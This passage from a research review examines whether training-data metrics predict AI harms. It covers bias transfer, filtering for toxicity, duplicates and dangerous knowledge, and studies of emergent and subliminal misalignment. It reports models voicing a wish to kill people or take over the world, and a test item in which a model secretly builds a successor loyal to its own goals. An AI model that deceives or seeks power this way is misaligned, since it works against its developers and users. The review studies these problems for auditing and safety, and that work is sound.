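The cue survived fine-tuning on every task tested. It remained stronger when only the last layer was retrained than when the whole network was. The researchers also tried to correct the bias by scattering yellow squares at random across the fine-tuning pictures, so that the square no longer predicted anything.

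| | Only the last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning pictures have no squares | Cue survives | Cue survives, but more weakly |
| Fine-tuning pictures have squares at random | Cue partly survives | Cue disappears |

Salman and colleagues explain the top row with a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. Fine-tuning on example i changes the weights w by:

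Δw = −η (p_i − y_i) x_i

Here p_i is the classifier's prediction, y_i is the correct label (0 or 1), x_i is the list of features, and η is the step size. If the feature for yellow squares is zero in every fine-tuning picture, its weight never changes. A deep network is more complicated because its layers share features, which may be why retraining all the layers weakened the cue.

Realistic biases behaved similarly. In one test, the team pretrained a model on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After they fine-tuned it on photographs with no people, it was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present. In another, they pretrained a model on faces in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. After they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women, it was still more likely to call a man old.

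They found that the more dog pictures had the square, the more sensitive the pretrained model was to it, but this relationship disappeared after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model whose pretraining data contained few squares could be as sensitive as one whose data contained many. An auditor who counted the squares could therefore have ranked the pretrained models correctly by sensitivity, but not the fine-tuned ones.

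Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic about fixing inherited bias. They pretrained one model to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared the false positive rates for women and men. The gender model was no more biased than the most biased of the other three on seven attributes, but was more biased on the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

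Starting from a biased model mattered more when gender predicted the attribute well in the fine-tuning data, when the attribute was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning pictures. The gender model and its comparison model became equally biased at about 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. At that point, their bias came from the fine-tuning data.

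Small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected much of the problem. The researchers fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used pretrained model, on data in which only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. The gap in false positive rates was 0.46. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 0.05 with a small loss. Where no new pictures were available, reweighting the existing ones also helped, though less.

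### Why the results differ

The square experiment explains most of the disagreement. Steed and colleagues' biographies contained many examples of the same stereotypes as the web, so fine-tuning determined the result whatever the model had learned before. When Steed and colleagues deleted the comments about gay and Jewish people, the fine-tuning data no longer covered those groups, and the model kept its earlier association, as did the model whose fine-tuning pictures had no squares.

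How much of the network is retrained also matters. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they think this explains why they could correct biases that persisted in some of Salman and colleagues' tests. Developers often freeze most of a network to save money, and a balanced fine-tuning set may not be enough to correct the bias in that case. Freezing also doesn't reliably preserve the benefit of starting with a less biased model. When Jin and colleagues froze the body of their hate-speech detectors, bias fell in one transfer and rose in the other, and both detectors became worse at spotting hate speech.

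Missing examples and misleading cues require different fixes. A model that has learned to treat gender as a sign of tired eyes needs counterexamples, while one that has seen soap only in pump bottles needs pictures of bar soap. Wang and Russakovsky simulated the soap problem with pairs of facial attributes, such as blond and brown hair, treating each pair as two forms of one category. They fine-tuned models on 128 pictures in which only 10% of the positive examples showed the form missing from pretraining. Raising that share to 30% made up for the gap in six of 12 pairs.

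They also fine-tuned models to recognise household objects photographed in homes around the world. With 128 fine-tuning pictures, about 13 of them from the more diverse collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet included the right object in its five guesses for 8.4% of pictures. A model pretrained on a geographically diverse dataset did so for 13.1%. Replacing about 13 of the other fine-tuning pictures with diverse ones raised the ImageNet model to 21.7%. For this task, a few relevant fine-tuning pictures improved accuracy more than a more diverse pretraining dataset did. But a developer has to know which pictures are missing, and auditing the pretraining data is one way to find out.

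### What pretraining text about AI does to an assistant

Pretraining could matter more for an assistant than for a classifier, because an assistant has to respond to situations that its post-training data may never cover. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power make a model more likely to choose such actions itself. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI, a controlled comparison that the classifier studies lacked.

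The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used lists of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. Some models received these documents throughout pretraining, and some only in a short extra stage at the end.

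The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad option. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the rates for the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents were based on. The last column is for models told in advance to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

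| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

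Filtering lost much of its advantage in post-training. It cut the misalignment rate by 14 points beforehand but by only 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the instruction given to the model. The filtered model hardly changed, while the model trained on unfiltered data improved and partly caught up. The 4-point difference is only about twice its standard error, which covers variation in question wording. The researchers trained each model once, so they can't tell how much the result depends on the random seed.

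Adding good examples had a much larger and more durable effect. It reduced the rate after post-training from 29% to 10% even on 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents. But in tests before post-training, fictional stories about kind and loyal AI characters had much less effect than documents about the same sorts of dilemma as the questions. A metric that counted all favourable mentions of AI would not have distinguished between these two kinds of text.

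The models given bad examples are the hardest for an auditor to assess. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout was worse than the model trained on ordinary text before post-training, but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. The model given such documents only at the end received about a tenth as many and finished far worse, at 46% compared with 27%. An auditor who counted the documents would have ranked these two models in the wrong order, because the count leaves out when the documents appeared in training.

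*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) suggests that the timing of training data also matters. In otherwise matched models, the text used at the end of pretraining affected how much post-training weakened a behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced.

Tice and colleagues' post-training resembled the fine-tuning pictures with no squares, because its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous user requests, while the test dealt with deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have erased more of the differences. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a choice. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can influence a post-trained model, but weak evidence about how much it influences the largest commercial assistants, which go through far more post-training.

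### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked inside a model for traces of pretraining. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers published copies of the model saved at many points in training. At each point, they had the model continue texts about a character with some trait, such as evil, and texts about a character with the opposite trait. They then subtracted one average pattern of internal activity from the other:

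v = h⁺ − h⁻

The result, v, is called a persona vector. Adding the "evil" vector to the model's activity as it wrote made its answers more malicious.

Usable vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training did not erase the traits' representations. It mostly made the evil and sycophancy vectors less effective, chiefly at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus, except that its early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) similarly reports that post-training largely preserves how three families of models represent stereotypes, with modest changes in their strength.

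These findings help explain how a trait could return after post-training seemed to remove it. They don't show that it will return, because the researchers had to push the model to bring the trait out. An assistant must represent evil well to write a convincing villain, but it may never act on it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages. But they didn't vary any training data, and Tice and colleagues' results give little reason to start so early. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout, when the models were tested after post-training.

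### Which dataset to audit

If a classifier has plenty of task data and its whole network is retrained, as with the tool for sorting job applications, the auditor should examine the fine-tuning data first. The auditor should check the labels and look for words that stand in for gender or race, since balancing the number of men and women may have no effect. Pretraining corpora are often secret and enormous, so it helps that the more informative dataset is usually the one the company already has.

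The auditor should also list the groups and situations missing from the fine-tuning data, because that is where associations from pretraining are most likely to survive. If a moderation tool's training comments never mention gay people, the count of toxic comments about them will be zero, but the model may still associate the word "gay" with toxicity. The auditor then needs to examine how the pretraining text uses the word or, if that text is unavailable, test the fine-tuned model on harmless sentences that contain it. The same checks are needed when the developer has only a few hundred examples or has frozen most of the network.

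When people use a pretrained model without further training, as they did with early versions of Stable Diffusion, the pretraining data are the right data to audit for stereotyped output. Steed and colleagues are sceptical about fixing pretrained models, but they still recommend careful curation for both pretraining and fine-tuning, partly because a pretrained model's output can demean people before anyone fine-tunes it.

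An auditor worried about insults or dangerous advice from an assistant can start with the post-training data, which usually address these problems directly. For deception or resistance to shutdown, the auditor should find out whether post-training covers such situations at all, then read the pretraining documents that discuss AI, starting with the last ones used. A total for the whole corpus doesn't show the order of the documents, so the auditor also needs the training schedule, which companies rarely publish.

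## Does improving the dataset metric reduce the harm?

An auditor who finds a bad score on a relevant dataset will usually advise the developer to improve the score, on the assumption that a model trained on the improved dataset will do less harm. Researchers have tested this assumption for stereotypes, toxic language, memorised text and dangerous knowledge by changing the data, retraining and comparing the models, though they measured the models' outputs and not damage to people. Improving the metric clearly helped with memorised text and dangerous knowledge. The effects on stereotypes were mostly small and hard to predict, and a less toxic corpus sometimes led to a more toxic finished model.

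### Stereotypes in models trained on 25 datasets

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, by Omar Yahia and colleagues, tested more than 780 saved copies of language models. These included 25 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data, and ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds.

The researchers measured bias with two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

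Within a corpus, word counts tracked these preferences. For each pair, the researchers compared how strongly the corpus links the group word u ("Italy") with the stereotyped word v_s and with its opposite v_a, counting words that occur within 40 words of each other:

Δ = PMI(u, v_s) − PMI(u, v_a)

Models tended to prefer the stereotype in the pairs where Δ was higher, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, was clear from step 2,000 onwards, and held for most types of bias in both corpora. This item-level association might lead a developer to expect that a corpus with weaker stereotyped associations would produce a less stereotyped model.

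Changing the corpus had much less regular effects. Five of the 25 models were trained on Dolma 1.7, DCLM-Baseline, or a mixture of these two large corpora.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

On StereoSet, the score rises and falls from one mixture to the next, and the model trained on the 75% mixture is more stereotyped than the models trained on either corpus alone. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rises at every step. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, and all five intervals overlap on both tests, so neither pattern is reliable.

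The ten models with different seeds show how far a score can move when the data stay the same.

| Test and type of bias | Standard deviation, ten seeds | Standard deviation, 25 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| StereoSet, overall | 0.84 | 1.14 |
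| StereoSet, gender | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| StereoSet, race | 1.10 | 1.76 |

With these standard deviations, two models that differ only in seed would be more than 3.4 points apart on CrowS-Pairs about one time in 20. The rise from Dolma to DCLM-Baseline is 3.0 points, so it could be chance. On StereoSet the equivalent limit is 2.3 points. The largest StereoSet gap in the mixture table is 2.5 points, but with ten possible comparisons, a gap of that size could also be chance.

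Scores for a single type of bias can vary far more between seeds. For physical appearance, the model from one seed scored the more stereotypical sentence higher in 46% of pairs, and the model from another seed did so in 65%. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs of this type, so each pair counts for 1.4 percentage points.

Random variation between training seeds also limits how well any dataset metric could predict a model's score. If the larger models vary with the seed as much as the smaller ones, the seed accounts for about half of the variance in the 25 overall scores (1.21²/1.77² is 0.47 for CrowS-Pairs, and 0.84²/1.14² is 0.54 for StereoSet). With one model per dataset, even a perfect metric would then reach a trial-level R² of only about 0.5.

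Yahia and colleagues also compared corpora before and after quality filtering, which keeps only the pages that a classifier rates highly. Keeping the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in the web corpus Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.9 points in DCLM-Baseline. On StereoSet, the same filter raised the score in both, by 2.0 and 1.0 points. A fall of 1.9 points is well within the range that different random seeds can produce, so the evidence that the filter has opposite effects on the two corpora is weak.

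A filter for educational pages had a clearer effect. On CrowS-Pairs, the score fell from 59.2% for DCLM-Baseline to 55.4% with the top 10% of pages and 52.0% with the top 3%. On StereoSet, the corresponding scores were 61.9%, 60.3% and 60.0%. The choice of data can therefore affect bias scores, at least on CrowS-Pairs, where the total fall is about twice the difference that changing the random seed would usually produce.

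The researchers computed Δ for two corpora, not for each of the 25 datasets, so the study can't show whether co-occurrence counts would have predicted that fall, and a trial-level R² can't be calculated from it. The study did find a consistent item-level association, but the dataset effects were mostly small, often differed between the two tests and were hard to distinguish from chance. Removing Reddit from Dolma, for instance, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A developer who knew only the item-level result could not have chosen well among these datasets.

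### Changing one feature at a time

The 25 datasets differ in many ways at once, and nobody designed them to reduce stereotypes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) made targeted changes to a corpus of about 100 million words and trained a small language model on each version. In the original corpus, male words were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender swapped, so for "she is a nurse" they would add "he is a nurse".

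Adding copies of the text with every gendered word swapped clearly lowered the average of the two stereotype scores, and the result was similar across four seeds. Adding the same number of ordinary duplicates lowered the average only slightly, so the balance mattered more than the extra text. Swapping every gendered word may have worked better than Steed and colleagues' balancing of pronouns because it leaves fewer other clues to gender. Steed and colleagues also used a task measure, whereas a stereotype score compares sentence probabilities, which the swapped copies change directly.

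The same team then cut the rate of toxic and hateful sentences from 3.4% to about zero in two ways: by deleting them, and by having a larger language model rewrite them politely. Deleting them reduced the stereotype scores substantially. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences did not, which suggests that the reduction came from removing toxic content rather than from having less text. Rewriting the toxic sentences lowered the scores surprisingly little, and Trhlik and colleagues think it may have introduced the larger model's own biases.

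Both edited corpora had a toxicity rate near zero, yet the models trained on them showed different levels of stereotyping. This comparison is close to the test that Prentice's condition requires.

### Filtering toxic text

Toxicity filters should do better at reducing toxic output, since the metric and the outcome are both the toxicity of text. In an early experiment, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) took GPT-2, a language model that had already learned from toxic web pages, and trained it further on non-toxic documents. The researchers tested the model by giving it the openings of sentences and sampling 25 continuations of each, a method that became standard.

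In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the text before training. They trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, with and without the documents that a classifier scored above 0.25 for toxicity, and replaced the removed documents with clean ones. For a model with a billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 59% to 36%. The falls were similar for three other models.

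The filter reduced the model's toxicity, but by much less than the metric would suggest. By the classifier's standard, hardly any toxic documents remained in the training data, and the test of the model's outputs used the same classifier, which favours the filter. Some of the remaining toxicity came from the prompts, many of which were toxic. But the model trained on filtered data still produced something toxic for 20% of the harmless prompts, compared with 34% without the filter.

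The team's own method reduced toxicity further without deleting any data. It estimates which tokens in the corpus most encourage toxic output, then penalises the model during training for predicting them. With about 2% of tokens penalised, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 59% to 6.5%, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The models with and without the penalty trained on the same corpus, so a count of toxic documents would be the same for both.

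### When toxic text made the finished model less toxic

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked how filtering affects a model that later goes through post-training. They noted an earlier study, led by Shayne Longpre, in which toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most fields. A model that can't recognise toxic language might also be harder to train not to use it.

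Researchers kept about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until the posts made up as much as 25% of the data. They trained two models with different random seeds at each proportion of 4chan data. Before post-training, adding toxic text increased toxicity, as expected, with the average score on the RealToxicityPrompts test rising from 31.2 out of 100 for models trained only on the clean text to 46.1 for those trained on 10% 4chan data.

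Post-training reversed the order. The table gives scores after training on example answers and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. ToxiGen is a second test that uses prompts about minority groups.

| Share of 4chan text | Example answers, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
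| 5% | 26.2 | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 25.8 | 13.0 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 25.8 | 13.2 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 26.4 | 16.0 | 29.3 |

DPO barely changed the model trained on clean text, but it cut the score of the model trained on 10% toxic text from 46.1 to 13.0. Adding toxic text beyond about 15% began to make the result worse again. With example answers alone, the toxic text helped by only about two points.

Li and colleagues explain this by how separately a model represents toxicity. A network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is:

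E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

In a toy network, a rare concept became less entangled with others as the researchers added more examples of it, which should make it easier to suppress without disturbing the others. In the language models, the researchers used simple classifiers to distinguish toxic from harmless text based on the models' internal activity. After the models trained on 4chan, the classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, but more parts of the network yielded very accurate classifiers.

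The researchers also tried steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. With steering, the 10% model's advantage partly depends on how much fluency a developer will give up. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 10% model worsened the prediction of ordinary text by about the same amount. At those settings, their scores on RealToxicityPrompts were almost equal, at 13.3 and 14.3, but the 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 compared with 19.8. The DPO result is stronger evidence because the two models' fluency was nearly the same.

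### Whether this is a surrogate paradox

A developer who removed the 4chan posts from the 10% corpus would improve the dataset metric by reducing it to zero, but would more than double the model's toxicity after DPO. That resembles the heart-drug trial, but it is a surrogate paradox only if better values of the surrogate are also associated with better outcomes.

Whether improving the dataset metric reduces the harm depends on which models an auditor studies. Less toxic data went with less toxic output before post-training, but with more toxic output after DPO when between 0% and 10% of the data was toxic. An auditor who had studied only pretrained models would therefore have given harmful advice, while one who had studied finished models would have seen the reversal. Validating the metric against one outcome and using it for another would be a mistake, though it isn't the surrogate paradox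 in the strict sense.

The pretrained model's toxicity is a better candidate for a paradoxical surrogate because, like a blood pressure reading, it is measured after the treatment. Here the treatment is removing toxic posts, which lowers the pretrained model's toxicity from 46.1 to 31.2 but worsens the final outcome. A paradox also requires that, among models trained on the same data, those less toxic before post-training are also less toxic after it. Two seeds per level are too few to tell whether this holds.

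The causes do match those in medicine. If Li and colleagues are right, toxic text affects the finished model in two ways, by making the model more inclined to write toxic language and by making that inclination easier to remove. The toxicity of the pretrained model reflects only the first effect.

This isn't enough evidence that developers need to add abusive text to their data. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on little text by current standards. 4chan posts also contain informal conversation as well as insults, so the toxicity may not be the only part that helped. Other behaviours may respond differently. When Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI from pretraining text, post-training removed most of the difference between filtered and unfiltered models but didn't reverse it.

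### Removing duplicates

Verbatim copying is the clearest case in which improving the dataset metric improves the model. OpenAI stopped finding cases of its model reproducing training images after it removed near-duplicates from its image data, and in 2022 two groups of researchers recommended deduplication for language models. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) later measured how memorisation depends on the number of copies in the training data.

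The researchers randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each in the training data. They first removed any existing documents that matched these items, so that the counts would be accurate. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Because the number of copies was assigned at random, a link between copies and memorisation within one model is causal.

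Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the point at which it became visible depended on the test. For a model with eight billion parameters:

| Copies in 100 billion tokens | What the model had memorised |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enough to raise its accuracy on some test questions |
| 4 | Wikipedia passages became measurably more predictable, but it did not recite more of them |
| 16 | It began to recite Wikipedia passages, and filled in missing details of biographies almost perfectly when given the rest |

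The risk also depends on the size of the corpus, the size of the model and when in training the copies appear, so a raw count of copies is not enough to predict it. When the researchers put the same items into a corpus five times as large, the model memorised them less, so the number of copies matters relative to the size of the corpus. Larger models memorised text from fewer copies. A smaller model that saw the items only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them throughout.

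The metric fails when the harm is leaking a fact rather than copying a text. Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of the same biographies, which a search for exact duplicates would not remove. The models still revealed personal details. An attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger model trained on many versions than against one trained on identical copies. Deduplicating its data gives a company reason to claim that its model will recite less, but not that people's addresses are safe.

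### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data can keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them with harmless benchmark questions on related topics. Its stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

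The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some ability, perhaps because they could eliminate implausible options. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated knowledge. The gap remained after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

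The filtered models still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore be as informative as an unfiltered one, and an audit of the pretraining data would not reveal this.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained mid-sized models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. The more they removed, the worse the models predicted medical text, and the models also got somewhat worse at biology. For the same loss in medicine, removing individual tokens harmed biology performance less than removing whole documents did.

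They express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, models trained with documents removed used about 30 times the computing power that an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. When tokens were removed instead, the ratio was more than 7,000. Both ratios grew with model size, so filtering may work even better on larger models. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

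Post-training did not undo the benefit, although it had for toxicity. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one.

### Why some metrics work and others don't

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model can't reconstruct a precise fact once the small part of the data it comes from is gone, but a propensity, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, needs no precise information. As evidence, they found that models other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models.

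The experiments fit the more general explanation that a metric works when it counts nearly everything that could teach the model the behaviour. The exact wording of a private letter appears only in copies of that letter, but its facts may also appear in paraphrases, and models trained on reworded biographies leaked the facts in them. Deleting medical documents leaves medical sentences in documents about other subjects, which would explain why deleting tokens worked so much better. A passage in a prompt can also supply information, and it restored the missing knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models.

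Stereotypes have far more sources, since any sentence about a man or woman at work can carry one. Replacing Dolma with another large text collection therefore mostly exchanges one set of such sentences for another. The gender swaps in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, which did work, changed all the sentences with gendered words at once. A model also needs few examples to learn toxic language, and users can supply more in their prompts.

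Improving a dataset metric is also more likely to reduce a harm when the causal path from the data to the harm is short. Seeing a passage many times leads almost directly to reciting it, and a later stage of training is unlikely to teach a model a medical fact that is missing from that stage's data. But a finished model's toxicity depends on how post-training acts on the tendencies and concepts learned in pretraining, which a count of toxic pages can't measure.

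This explanation comes from looking back at a few experiments, most of them on small models, and nobody has yet varied the number of alternative sources while holding everything else fixed. Still, before promising that improving a metric will reduce a harm, an auditor can check whether the model could learn the same thing from other sources. If someone's home address appears on four web pages, a developer can delete those pages, and the model will have little chance of learning it. A chatbot's condescension toward older people probably can't be traced to a short list of pages, so the developer would have to retrain and test the model to find out whether removing any pages had helped.

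## Can harm be forecast from data that look harmless?

Auditors can count only what they recognise, such as an insult, a duplicate or a medical fact. Since 2025, researchers have made models malicious by fine-tuning them on computer code, and have passed a preference from one model to another through lists of numbers. A search for harmful statements would find nothing in either kind of data. Several teams have therefore tried to forecast a model's behaviour by using another language model, or the model they plan to train, to analyse the data more deeply. The best-tested method ranks fine-tuning datasets by risk much better than chance, but it forecasts only answers to multiple-choice questions, and only for small datasets.

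### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on examples of one narrow fault can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They describe the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that has a security hole, though the requests didn't ask for insecure code. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming.

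How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model usually behaved.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, one with secure code and one with the same insecure code but requests that gave an innocent reason for wanting it, such as teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither dataset produced the effect. A program that counts security holes would give the original dataset and the version with innocent requests the same score, although only the original made the model malicious. This clearly violates Prentice's condition, which requires datasets with the same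 metric value to lead to the same outcome.

The difference is less clear in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of openly downloadable models in which the teaching version also raised misalignment, though by less than the original did. In the paper's own tests, neither version consistently produced more misalignment than the other.

The OpenAI team found that training on wrong advice can misalign a model, as training on insecure code does. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became misaligned when trained on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not when trained on correct ones. The subtle errors, which a reviewer is more likely to overlook, caused slightly more misalignment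 than the obvious ones.

Even an auditor who could spot every error couldn't rely on the error rate to predict harm. GPT-4o gave malicious answers to 61.5% of the test questions after training on the health dataset with subtly wrong answers throughout, and to 17.7% after training on the code dataset with insecure code throughout. When half of the answers in each dataset were wrong, the rates fell to 18% for the health dataset and zero for the code dataset.

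Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### The same data in different models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds for each. Insecure code made only two of the 12 clearly more misaligned with both seeds, and each of those two has more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became clearly more misaligned with only one seed. However, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used other narrowly harmful datasets and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

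The length of training matters too. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier saved copy that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was no more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of the 40 steps, and its alignment got sharply worse after that. Later training can also undo misalignment. The OpenAI team removed nearly all of GPT-4o's by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code.

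A cleaner pretraining corpus did not protect models against this kind of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that Tice and colleagues found emergent misalignment under all four of their pretraining conditions, including the one whose model had behaved best before fine-tuning.

### Subliminal learning

Insecure code contains flaws, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that have no visible connection to it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's choice more often than it had before fine-tuning.

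The teacher's preference for owls passed to the student when both came from the same base model, and mostly did not otherwise. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. The change to the teacher's weights that makes it prefer owls also slightly alters the numbers it writes. Training a student with the same starting weights to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in roughly the same direction, so it picks up the preference too. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers by changing its weights in some other way.

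*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. The study used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median rise in probability among those students.

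| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The teacher and student therefore do not need a shared starting point, but without one the numbers usually have only a tiny effect. However, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In this training, the student uses text it wrote itself, screened for any mention of the animal, so auditing the text would be pointless.

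For Pythia, much of the signal was in how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, which an auditor could count. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random draw from those frequencies, and the new lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect. In a second family of models, OLMo, they produced only 5% to 36%. But an auditor who counted the numbers could not tell that a surplus of some of them meant "owl", because they have that meaning only for certain models.

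### Why a metric of the data alone falls short

Write E(D, M) for the effect of training model M on dataset D. A dataset metric m(D) depends only on the data. If the same lists of numbers give one model a preference and leave another unchanged, then:

E(D, M₁) ≠ E(D, M₂), while m(D) is the same for both

Any forecast made from m(D) alone must be wrong for at least one of the two models. The effect depends on both the data and the model, so no metric of the data alone can fully capture it. Such a metric can at most estimate the average effect over some range of models. That may be good enough if most of the variation in harm comes from the data, but much less useful if it comes from how particular models respond to particular data.

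Auditors can respond by including the model in the measurement. The result is no longer strictly a dataset metric, because it changes with the model, but they can still compute it before training.

### Projecting the data onto persona vectors

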